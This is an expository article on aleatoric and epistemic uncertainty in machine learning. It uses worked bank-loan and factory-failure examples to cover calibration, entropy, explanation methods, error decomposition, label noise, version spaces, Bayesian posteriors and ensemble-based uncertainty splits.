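# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning, and how to carry uncertainty into explanations of models

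## The two kinds of uncertainty and what it means to explain a model

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are two reasons why a prediction can be in doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty is the doubt about an outcome that remains even when the true probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. Machine-learning researchers apply the distinction to models that learn from data, such as a bank's model of which borrowers will repay. It also matters to people who build tools to explain these models, because an explanation that omits uncertainty can make an unreliable prediction look reliable.

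The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019; journal version 2021) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary can resolve the uncertainty about the word, which means head, but even the best model of the coin yields only probabilities.

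A forecast can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Kull and Flach (2014), in *Reliability Maps*, describe a weather forecaster who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or very unsure of her best estimate of 20% because she has little data. In the first case, rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but more records would hardly change the forecast. The 20% forecast sounds more informative, but another season of records might change it to 5% or 40%.

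### Where the words come from

"Aleatoric" means relating to chance, and "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces the pair back to arguments over what probability is. In its account of Hacking's 1975 history, the words separate two notions of probability from the period between Pascal and Laplace: the stable frequency of an event and a degree of belief. Later writers, including Hora (1996), used the words for uncertainty in modelling and split the total into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Hora argued that a clean and unique split is often impossible.

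*Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how risk analysts separated the two kinds of uncertainty when they assessed the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US nuclear-waste repository. They treated uncertainty about which disruptions might strike the site over a regulatory period of 10,000 years separately from uncertainty about many of the inputs to the calculation, whose values they did not know precisely.

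An early example in machine learning is *Reliable Classification* (2014), by Senge, Bösner and colleagues. Their method for yes-or-no predictions returns a degree of each kind of uncertainty along with the prediction, and they tried it on data about patients with chest pain. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the distinction to neural networks that label every pixel of an image. Their network showed high aleatoric uncertainty at object edges and for objects far from the camera. In one image it failed to mark out a footpath, where epistemic uncertainty was high but aleatoric uncertainty was not.

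The terms spread quickly after that, and researchers used them inconsistently. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that researchers had defined epistemic uncertainty through densities, information and variances, which are different quantities. They think two words are too few for everything that people want to measure. Their complaint seems right about the mathematics, and it is a good reason to check what an author computed under either name, but the kichwa example still holds.

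### Predictions, calibration and entropy

The usual setting is supervised learning. A learning algorithm receives $N$ training examples, each a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ of a description and an outcome. For a bank, $x_i$ might hold a past borrower's income and debts, and $y_i$ whether she repaid. The algorithm has to pick a function $h$, called a hypothesis, that maps new descriptions to outcomes. The functions open to it make up the hypothesis space: all straight-line formulas, say, or all settings of the weights in a particular neural network. Commonly it picks the hypothesis with the smallest average loss on the training examples,

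$$R_{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how bad each error is. What the bank wants is a small expected loss on borrowers it hasn't met, and the training average only estimates that, which is one way for epistemic uncertainty to get in.

A probabilistic prediction gives each possible outcome $y$ a probability $p(y \mid x)$ based on the input $x$. For example, a model might predict that a borrower has a 70% chance of default. If 70% were the true probability for people with her description, all the remaining uncertainty about whether she will default would be aleatoric. But we can't tell from the prediction alone whether 70% is the true probability.

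One check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the borrowers to whom a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of default, about 70% default. Calibration is a property of a long run of predictions. Kull and Flach point out that a model that gives every case the overall rate is perfectly calibrated. If one borrower in ten defaults, a model that outputs 10% for everybody is calibrated but can't distinguish between borrowers.

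Kull and Flach split the squared gap between stated and true probabilities into miscalibration and what they call grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same number to cases whose true probabilities differ. They fitted a simple model to 20 artificial data points with known true probabilities. Among cases that the model scored at 0.5, the true probability averaged 0.5675. The average squared gap for these cases was 0.0147, of which 0.0046 came from miscalibration and 0.0101 from grouping. Adjusting the scores afterwards can remove only the 0.0046, and removing the rest requires a new model.

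Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable an outcome is under a given distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

A fair coin has $-0.5\log_2 0.5 - 0.5\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit of entropy, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469$ bits. Bickford Smith and colleagues follow earlier statisticians in interpreting entropy in terms of decisions. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. She minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her honest beliefs, and that minimum is the entropy of those beliefs. If she instead guesses a single number and the penalty is the squared error, the minimum is the variance. So the right measure of uncertainty depends on the penalty she faces.

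Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so for the person who doesn't know Swahili, the coin and the word both have an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A single distribution over outcomes is therefore not enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### When the distinction changes a decision

It may not be worth separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians, who treat probability as degree of belief, often argue that someone who has to decide now needs only one probability, and that its origin doesn't matter.

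Senge and colleagues compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias, for which every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaging over the possible biases gives the second coin a probability of one half for heads, the same as the fair coin, so any bet on the next toss has the same expected payoff with either coin.

A panel that reviewed methods for estimating earthquake hazard makes a similar point in the National Academies Press chapter *Treatment of Uncertainty*. Before a coin is flipped, the uncertainty about how it will land is aleatoric. Once it has landed but nobody has looked, the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic, and a rational person should bet the same way in both cases.

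This argument looks correct for a single forced bet, but it weakens once there is something to learn. Suppose both coins come up heads once. The fair coin's chance of heads next time is still 1/2, but the unknown coin's is now 2/3 (our own calculation). So it's worth paying to watch a toss of the unknown coin before betting, but not a toss of the fair one. The National Academies panel reached much the same conclusion about buildings. If estimates of the hazard may change during a building's life, the design should account for that now, because strengthening a finished building after the estimate rises costs far more than a fall in the estimate saves.

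The distinction matters when someone can wait, investigate or decline. Senge and colleagues note that a doctor who knows her doubt comes from unfamiliarity with the disease can consult the literature or a colleague. Similarly, active learning selects the unlabelled examples that are most worth an expert's time to label. Gruber and colleagues report a 2022 comparison by Nguyen and co-workers in which labelling cases with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing cases either at random or by entropy, while labelling cases with high aleatoric uncertainty didn't help.

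Which uncertainty should lead a model to abstain is less clear-cut, because it depends on the reason for abstaining. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) compares a rule that rejects cases when total uncertainty is high with one that considers only epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic rule accepts a case with a nearly 50/50 outcome if the model does about as well on it as the best possible predictor would. This suits a clinic that refers hard cases to a specialist, since it gains nothing by referring cases on which the specialist, with the same information, would also be guessing. But a bank that just wants few defaults has good reason to reject a loan with a 50% risk of default, even when that risk is well understood.

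One can also accept the risk and charge for it, as a lender does by setting an interest rate that covers a well-established default rate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes this approach as suited to cases where the aim is a low average loss and there is plenty of data that reflects the process in question. Aleatoric uncertainty is then the main concern. According to the paper, epistemic uncertainty cannot be "priced in" this way, though a doctor liable for one patient may still want to know how limited the evidence is.

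### Four ways to explain one refusal

A black-box model is a trained model that we study only through its inputs and outputs. Its users can see that it rejected a loan application but not why, and explanation methods try to supply the reason. We can compare the relevant forms of explanation using one invented case. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has debts of €9,000 and started her job a year ago. The model estimates her probability of default at 0.70, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.50.

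A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the black-box model near one case. For this applicant, it might be a formula in which the probability of default rises by 5 percentage points for every extra €1,000 of debt and falls by 2 points for every extra €100 of monthly income. The formula is not meant to hold for applicants with very different finances, such as a millionaire. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a local surrogate by generating variations on the case, running the black-box model on them, and fitting a simple linear model to the outputs. It then returns the linear model's weights.

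A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain answer. For example, if debts exceed €8,000 and monthly income is below €2,200, the answer is refusal. The Anchor method looks for rules whose conditions are enough, with high probability, to keep the model's answer the same when the other features vary.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. If the model's average output over all applicants is 0.30 and its output for this applicant is 0.70, the attribution might assign +0.25 to her debts, +0.10 to her income and +0.05 to her short time in the job. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) returns numbers that add up to the difference between the two outputs, here 0.40.

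A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. With debts of €4,000, the applicant would have scored 0.45, and the bank would have lent her the money. She can act on this more easily than on a list of contributions, at least if she can afford to pay off €5,000.

All of these describe the model rather than directly describing borrowers. Fidelity is how well an explanation's predictions agree with those of the black-box model, and an explanation can have perfect fidelity to a model that is badly wrong about who defaults. *Uncertainty in XAI* (2024), a review of uncertainty in explainable AI, repeats a warning that when an explanation looks unreasonable, the fault may lie with the model or with the method that produced the explanation. You can't always tell which by looking at the explanation.

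### Three questions about uncertainty

Adding uncertainty to an explanation can therefore mean several things, and much of the literature runs them together.

An explanation can include the uncertainty of the model's prediction. For instance, a rule can end in "refuse, with a probability of default of 0.70" instead of just "refuse". LUX, a rule explainer by Szymon Bobek and Grzegorz Nalepa, takes this approach.

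The content of an explanation can itself be uncertain. LIME draws its variations at random, so a second run might put the effect of €1,000 of debt at 3 points instead of 5, while the model's output for the applicant stays at 0.70. An explanation can be highly uncertain when the prediction is not, and vice versa. If a model outputs 0.50 for every applicant, its predictions are as uncertain as they can be, but the explanation that no feature makes any difference is certain.

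An explanation can also address why the model is unsure. *Uncertainty in XAI* explicitly distinguishes this line of work from work on the uncertainty of explanations. The model may be unsure about applicants with large debts and new jobs because the bank has rarely lent to such people, in which case more records of them would help. Or the bank may have lent to thousands of them and seen about half default, in which case more records of the same kind would not reduce the uncertainty.

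## Deciding which part of the uncertainty can be reduced

A bank considering collecting more records needs to know how much they could improve its predictions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman approach this question by comparing three predictors: the best possible one, the best one in the family the learner can choose from, and the one the learner produced.

### From the best possible predictor to the learned one

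Take an invented factory that wants to predict from a machine's temperature whether it will fail within a year. A third of the machines run cold, a third warm and a third hot, at evenly spaced temperatures, and the true chances of failure are 60%, 10% and 60%. The outcome $y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. (All the calculations about factories below are our own.)

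For each input, the pointwise Bayes predictor $f^*$ gives the answer with the smallest expected loss under the true distribution of outcomes:

$$f^*(x) = \arg\min_{\hat y} \int \ell(\hat y, y)\, dP(y \mid x).$$

With squared error, the best answer is the average outcome, so $f^*$ gives 0.10 for a warm machine. Someone who knows this still can't tell which warm machines will fail, and that remaining doubt is aleatoric uncertainty. The best answer depends on the loss. If the factory needs a yes or a no, and a missed failure costs twenty times as much as a needless repair, it should repair every warm machine, even though the chance of failure is still 10%.

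The best hypothesis $h^*$ has the smallest expected loss within the hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$:

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h), \qquad R(h) = \int \ell(h(x), y)\, dP(x, y).$$

Suppose the engineers consider only straight-line formulas. The true chances form a V, and the best-fitting straight line is flat, at 0.43. For warm machines, this line is off by 33 percentage points. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether there is a gap like this between $h^*$ and $f^*$.

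The learned hypothesis $\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_{emp}(h)$ has the smallest average loss on the training examples. If the engineers have records of ten machines at each temperature, and 15 of the 30 failed, the learned line gives 0.50 for a warm machine. Approximation uncertainty is doubt about the gap between $\hat h$ and $h^*$, which is 0.07 here. More records would tend to close this gap, but the line would then settle at 0.43, not 0.10. The engineers see only the 0.50, so they can't tell how large either gap is.

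The names are easy to mix up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that readers may take "model uncertainty" to mean doubt about a single learned function, because many people call such a function a model. Gruber and colleagues use "estimation uncertainty" for doubt about the gap between $\hat h$ and $h^*$, because statisticians usually apply "approximation error" to the gap between $h^*$ and $f^*$.

They also connect the three parts to a standard result in statistics. Let $\hat y$ be the prediction for an input $x$, and average over all the training sets $\mathcal{D}$ that the learner might have received. Then

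$$E[(Y - \hat y)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + \mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{D}}(\hat y \mid x) + \mathrm{bias}(\hat y \mid x)^2.$$

The variance of the outcome corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty, the variance of the prediction to approximation uncertainty, and the bias to model uncertainty. For a warm machine, these three terms add up to 0.090 + 0.006 + 0.111 = 0.207. Collecting a hundred times as many records would lower the total only to 0.201, while using a model family that includes V-shaped curves could bring it close to 0.090.

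Gruber and colleagues caution that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty don't add up to the total under every measure. In linear regression, the width of a prediction interval depends on the square root of the summed variances. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 and the estimation error has one of 3, the combined standard deviation is 5, not 7.

### Changing the setting changes the label

Hüllermeier and Waegeman define irreducible uncertainty relative to a setting, which consists of the inputs, the possible outputs, the hypothesis space and the distribution of the data. More training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty within a fixed setting, but people can often change the setting, for example by measuring something new.

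Suppose 100 machines at a second factory show the same temperature, and 40 of them fail. The engineers then install a vibration sensor, which splits the machines into two groups.

| Group | Machines | Failures | Entropy of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same temperature | 100 | 40 | 0.971 bits |
| Same temperature, high vibration | 40 | 38 | 0.286 bits |
| Same temperature, low vibration | 60 | 2 | 0.211 bits |

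The average entropy after the split is $0.4 \times 0.286 + 0.6 \times 0.211 \approx 0.241$ bits. If these failure rates are the true probabilities, all 0.971 bits are aleatoric for someone who has only the thermometer, and more temperature readings would not reduce them. Someone who can install the sensor can reduce that uncertainty by about three quarters on average.

The same holds for the variance. Writing $Z$ for the unmeasured vibration, Gruber and colleagues split the variance at a given temperature as follows:

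$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x, Z)] + E[\mathrm{bias}(x, Z)^2],$$

where the bias is the error from ignoring $Z$. Here 0.240 = 0.038 + 0.202. The 0.202 is part of the aleatoric uncertainty in the temperature-only setting, but it counts as epistemic from the point of view of someone who has both sensors.

With the sensor, each probability rests on fewer rows. One more failure would move the overall rate by 1 percentage point, but it would move the rate by 2.5 points in the high-vibration group and by 1.7 in the low-vibration group. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that adding features reduces aleatoric uncertainty and increases epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. In this example, the sensor is so informative that the usual sampling error falls from 4.9 points to 3.4 in the high-vibration group and 2.3 in the low-vibration group, since rates near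 0% or 100% vary less from sample to sample. If a useless sensor split the machines into two groups of 50 with 20 failures each, the entropy would stay at 0.971 bits and the sampling error in each group would rise to 6.9 points.

A fall in the observed entropy is also weak evidence that a sensor helps. Splitting the same records in any way, even by coin toss, either lowers the average observed entropy or leaves it unchanged. Ten yes-or-no sensors have 1,024 possible combinations of readings, far more than the 100 machines, and a group that contains a single machine has an observed entropy of zero whatever its true chance of failure. So the engineers should check the improvement on machines that weren't used to fit the model.

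Even a useful feature can make some cases less predictable. If each vibration group had contained 20 of the 40 failures, the high-vibration machines would have had a failure rate of 50% and an entropy of 1 bit, slightly more than before the split. A model that omits a relevant variable can therefore understate the aleatoric uncertainty of some cases and overstate it for others, as Gruber and colleagues point out.

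Changing the output can also change the uncertainty. If the factory wants to know which part will fail, and half of the 40 failures come from bearings and half from motors, the entropy at the given temperature rises from 0.971 to 1.371 bits.

The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", and that an uncertainty that is aleatoric in one model may be epistemic in another. A model of analysis includes the choice of what to describe as well as the formula that links the variables. For example, according to *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, simpler earthquake hazard models have smaller epistemic uncertainty but larger aleatoric variability because they leave more effects unmodelled.

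The two kinds of uncertainty can also be hard to separate within one model. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, note that the two often coexist and interact in engineering. For instance, the wind load on a building varies by chance, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records. Li and colleagues conclude that any model of this aleatoric uncertainty is also epistemically uncertain, and improves as records accumulate.

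In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an experiment can reduce, so it depends on which experiments are available in a given setting. They measure it by the expected fall in entropy. Reading the vibration sensor counts as an experiment, and it reduces expected entropy by 0.971 − 0.241 = 0.730 bits.

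They use this definition to criticize a 2024 method by Hou and co-workers, which measures how much clarifying an ambiguous question would reduce a language model's uncertainty about the answer. Hou and co-workers called this uncertainty aleatoric because it comes from the data, yet suggested asking the user for a clarification, which would reduce it. The criticism seems right for a chatbot that can ask, but if a system has to answer a fixed batch of questions with nobody to consult, the uncertainty from ambiguity is irreducible.

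### Errors in the data

Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)$ and all other uncertainty as epistemic. They find this definition of epistemic uncertainty too vague to be very useful, because flaws in the data affect predictions in ways that neither term describes well.

If the first factory's thermometer is inaccurate, some of the machines it records as warm are actually hot. Outcomes then vary more among machines with the same reading than among machines with the same true temperature. This extra variation from measurement error in the input is aleatoric for anyone who has to predict from that thermometer, but a better thermometer would remove it.

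Errors in the recorded outcomes have a different effect. For a yes-or-no outcome, Gruber and colleagues show that the probability that a model learns from the records is

$$P(\text{recorded failure}) = P(\text{true failure}) + P(\text{false alarm}) - P(\text{missed failure}),$$

all for a given input. Suppose technicians record the wrong outcome for one machine in ten, whether or not it failed. For warm machines, whose true chance of failure is 10%, the records converge on $0.10 + 0.09 - 0.01 = 0.18$. More records only make the 18% more precise. It doesn't help that failures and non-failures have the same error rate, since the errors cancel only if the true probability is one half.

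Some disagreement between labellers is systematic. Gruber and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which experts from different institutes gave the same code to 57% of the occupations that survey respondents described. Two experts from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. Part of what looks like random noise therefore comes from each institute's habits, and a model could account for it if its inputs included who did the coding.

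Missing records can distort a probability just as badly. If half of the 40 failed machines in the earlier example of 100 also lost their logs, an analyst who uses only the complete records sees 20 failures among 80 machines, a rate of 25% instead of 40%. More data collected in the same way would still give about 25%. The loss is harmless only if, among machines with the same inputs, the chance that a record survives doesn't depend on whether the machine failed.

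A factory's records might also cover only customers who bought a service contract. Survey researchers study such problems with the Total Survey Error framework, which traces how errors enter at each stage from a survey's design to its results. Gruber and colleagues use "data uncertainty" for doubt about how a dataset relates to the real world.

It seems reasonable to call the effects of wrong labels and lost records epistemic, since better information would remove them. These examples suggest that uncertainty can be reducible even when more rows of data would not reduce it.

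### When it is safe to ignore model uncertainty

Most methods assume that the hypothesis space contains $f^*$, and so leave out model uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that measuring it would require considering many candidate families and expressing doubt about which is right. They don't think this is feasible in practice, and they point out that some assumptions are unavoidable, because data alone support no conclusions about new cases.

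The assumption is easier to accept for flexible learners, such as neural networks or nearest-neighbour methods (which predict from the most similar past cases). These can represent almost any pattern, so $h^*$ is close to $f^*$. If the first factory replaces its straight line with a separate failure rate for each temperature, $h^*$ becomes exactly right. But approximation uncertainty increases, because the estimate for warm machines now uses ten records instead of 30, and its typical sampling error rises from 8 to 9.5 points. The change is worthwhile here because it removes a bias of 33 points, but approximation uncertainty grows quickly when there are many inputs and little data.

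Gruber and colleagues reject the claim that flexibility makes model uncertainty negligible, because it assumes that all the relevant inputs are available and measured without error. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman define $f^*$ relative to the available inputs, so for them a missing vibration sensor adds to aleatoric uncertainty, not to model uncertainty. But the objection is strong when labels are wrong or records are missing, because a flexible network would then learn the wrong probabilities, however closely it fits the data.

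With a rigid model family, extra data can do harm by making the learner more confident in a wrong estimate. After 3,000 records, the factory's straight line gives warm machines a probability of 43%, with a sampling error of only 0.8 percentage points. A measure that covers only approximation uncertainty would show almost no epistemic uncertainty here, although the estimate is still 33 points too high. The remaining uncertainty would look like chance, with an entropy of 0.987 bits at the estimated 43% instead of 0.469 bits at the true 10%.

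In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that this problem affects widely used methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Bias that the methods don't account for makes them overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that a second-order model, which outputs a distribution over probabilities, can still be trusted locally if the spread of that distribution is calibrated.

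The two papers define bias differently. Jiménez and colleagues measure it against the true probability for a particular input, while *Can we trust our models?* averages over cases that receive the same prediction. The factory's flat line, like the bank model that outputs 10% for everybody, is right on average, so this averaging would not reveal its error on warm machines. The reply therefore offers some reassurance about calibrated models, but not about whether the model family was a good choice.

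Even a correct family is not enough if the distribution of the data changes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example of estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses, which works only if nobody swaps the coin between tosses. At the second factory, a temperature-only model gives a 40% chance of failure because 40% of the machines at that temperature vibrate strongly. If the factory opens a new site where only 10% do, the true rate there is $0.1 \times 95\% + 0.9 \times 3.3\% = 12.5\%$. The model's estimate would stay near 40% with more records from the old site. A model with both sensors would remain correct if the failure rate within each vibration group stayed the same.

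### Labelling the sources in practice

The first step is to write down the inputs, the outcome of interest, the family of models and the population to which the predictions will apply. The outcome needs particular care, because "the machine fails" and "a technician records a failure" are different targets. The next step is to list what someone could observe or change, and how much money or effort each would take. An analyst can label each source of doubt only after these steps, as here for the factories.

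| Source of doubt | Label in the fixed setting | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measures vibration | Aleatoric | A new sensor, which changes the setting |
| Few records at this temperature | Epistemic (approximation) | More records |
| Only straight lines allowed | Epistemic (model) | A more flexible family |
| Technicians mislabel outcomes | Epistemic if the target is the true outcome, aleatoric if it is the recorded one | Rechecking labels |
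| Logs of failed machines are lost | Epistemic | Recovering logs or correcting for the loss |
| Machines move to a new site | Outside the setting | Records from the new site |

Some label noise can be reduced, and calling all of it irreducible is a common error. Rechecking a sample of labels takes little work compared with collecting a new dataset, and it can reveal careless mistakes and systematic differences between labellers.

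Adding more rows won't correct a wrong model family. A simple test is to train on increasing amounts of data and track the error on separate test cases. If the error levels off, a more flexible family is worth trying. If that clearly reduces the error, the old family was at least part of the problem. If it doesn't, the remaining error may be aleatoric, but the flexible model may also have too little data. Test cases with the same faulty labels or missing logs as the training data won't reveal those faults, so someone has to check the records directly.

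## Representing and measuring what the learner does not know

Even after an engineer has decided which doubts are epistemic, she needs a way to measure them for each new machine. The model's predicted probability isn't enough, because it doesn't show how much the learner knows. (The worked numbers below are our own calculations.)

A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over hypotheses, weighting each by its probability. If $\theta$ is a coin's chance of heads and $p(\theta)$ is the learner's belief about it, the prediction is

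$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \theta\, p(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

As before, this comes to 1/2 for both the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, wrote that not knowing the chances of events and knowing them to be equal are "two quite different states of knowledge".

Even if we keep the whole distribution $p(\theta)$, a uniform one is a questionable way to represent ignorance, because it may not stay uniform when we describe the same thing in another way. Suppose we know only that a cube's sides are between 1 and 2 cm long. A uniform distribution over the length gives a 50% chance that the sides are shorter than 1.5 cm, which means a volume below 3.375 cm³. A uniform distribution over the volume, from 1 to 8 cm³, gives the same event a chance of about 34%. We know only the range in both cases, so it is hard to see how either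 distribution could express only ignorance.

The objection matters most when data are scarce, which is also when epistemic uncertainty is large. After one toss that lands heads, a uniform prior on $\theta$ gives heads a probability of 0.67 on the next toss. A prior that Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946, which doesn't depend on how we describe the quantity, gives 0.75. After 14 heads in 20 tosses, the two priors give 0.68 and 0.69.

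A set of possibilities avoids the problem, because a side length between 1 and 2 cm and a volume between 1 and 8 cm³ allow the same cubes. We can also weaken the claim a set makes by adding a candidate without changing the others, whereas raising one probability means lowering another.

### Version spaces

The simplest representation of this kind is a version space, the set of all hypotheses that agree with every record so far:

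$$\mathcal{V} = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N\}.$$

This approach, which goes back to Tom Mitchell's work in 1977, assumes that the input fully determines the outcome, that the records contain no errors, and that the hypothesis space contains the true rule.

Suppose all machines of one type fail exactly when their temperature reaches the same unknown threshold, a whole number from 61 to 76 °C. The usual measure of a set's uncertainty is the Hartley measure, the logarithm of its size, so the uncertainty over the 16 possible thresholds is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. If one machine survives at 68 °C, half of the thresholds are ruled out and 3 bits remain. If another then fails at 72 °C, only the thresholds from 69 to 72 are left, or 2 bits.

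The uncertainty of a prediction depends on the new machine's temperature. At 75 °C all four remaining hypotheses predict failure, so the outcome is certain even though the threshold isn't. At 70 °C two predict failure and two predict survival, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome.

All of this uncertainty is epistemic, because the method assumes that outcomes do not depend on chance. This assumption also makes the method fragile. If a technician wrongly records that a machine survived at 74 °C, no hypothesis agrees with all the records, and the version space is empty.

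The size of a version space also depends on what the learner assumes at the start. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a learner that must find a rectangle containing all the positive examples. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, the data determine the classes of two of three new points, but if the rectangle may be tilted, they determine none. Stronger assumptions therefore reduce the measured uncertainty, whether or not they are true.

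### Posterior distributions

Bayesian inference replaces the surviving set with a distribution over hypotheses. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under that hypothesis:

$$p(h \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(h)\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid h).$$

Each hypothesis gives a particular machine some probability of failure, so the posterior over hypotheses gives a distribution over that probability, called a second-order distribution. Suppose the prior is uniform and the learner has 0, 2 or 20 records of similar machines, half of which failed. The average predicted probability is 0.5 in all three cases, but the standard deviation of the second-order distribution is 0.29 with no records, 0.22 with 2 and 0.10 with 20.

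It isn't obvious how to measure the amount of epistemic uncertainty in this distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that entropy is a poor choice because it ignores where the probability lies. A belief spread evenly over chances from 0.25 to 0.75 has the same entropy as one spread evenly over chances below 0.25 and above 0.75, but their standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.38.

The variance distinguishes these beliefs, but it isn't largest for the uniform distribution. If someone is sure that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks both equally likely, her belief about the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.29 for a uniform belief. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider this a defect, because the uniform belief could be regarded as the least informed. It seems less of a defect for choosing what to observe next, since she could learn which kind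 of coin she has from a single toss.

### Splitting the total

A widely used alternative, which Depeweg and co-workers proposed in 2018, measures the uncertainty about the outcome itself and divides it into two parts. In practice, a learner approximates the posterior with an ensemble, a collection of $M$ models that each make a prediction. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to outcome $y$, and let $\bar p(y)$ be the average over all members. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

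$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log_2 \bar p(y) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_y p_i(y)\log_2 \bar p(y).$$

Replacing $\log_2 \bar p(y)$ with $\log_2 p_i(y) - \log_2 \frac{p_i(y)}{\bar p(y)}$ gives

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_y p_i(y)\log_2\frac{p_i(y)}{\bar p(y)}.$$

The average entropy of the members measures aleatoric uncertainty, because fixing a member removes the doubt about which one is right. The remaining term is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. It measures how much we expect to learn about which member is right from seeing the outcome, and it is zero only if all the members agree.

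Here are two ensembles with four members each. Both give an average probability of failure of 0.5.

| Members' probabilities of failure | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |

In the second ensemble, each member is fairly confident, and most of the doubt comes from their disagreement.

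There is a similar split for the variance. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

This holds because the first term on the right equals $\bar p$ minus the average of $p_i^2$, and the second equals the average of $p_i^2$ minus $\bar p^2$. The first ensemble gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and the second gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. Epistemic uncertainty makes up 64% of the second ensemble's total by this measure but 53% by entropy, so a percentage means little unless we know which split produced it.

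When the outcome is a number, each member of an ensemble can predict a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. The aleatoric part is the average of the $\sigma_i^2$, and the epistemic part is the variance of the $\mu_i$. If two networks predict that a machine will last 90 and 110 days, each with a standard deviation of 10 days, both parts equal 100 and the total standard deviation is about 14 days.

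A network can learn $\sigma$ even though no record contains it. Kendall and Gal trained networks to output $\sigma$ along with the mean, using a loss that for a single case amounts to

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma.$$

A large $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for an error but adds a penalty of its own. For an error of 10 days, the loss is 3.61 when $\sigma = 5$, 2.80 when $\sigma = 10$ and 3.12 when $\sigma = 20$. The network therefore minimizes its loss by outputting a $\sigma$ that matches the typical size of its errors on similar cases.

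Both splits take the members' own probabilities or variances at face value, and researchers dispute whether the entropy split measures what its labels claim.

### Ensembles, dropout and Gaussian processes

Neural networks have too many weights for anyone to compute the posterior exactly. A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a distribution, usually a Gaussian (bell curve), and training adjusts these distributions to approximate the posterior. To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights from these distributions and runs the network with each. Other methods produce a set of networks more simply.

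A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. It is easy to implement and needs little tuning, and its members can train in parallel. But five members need about five times as much computing and storage as one.

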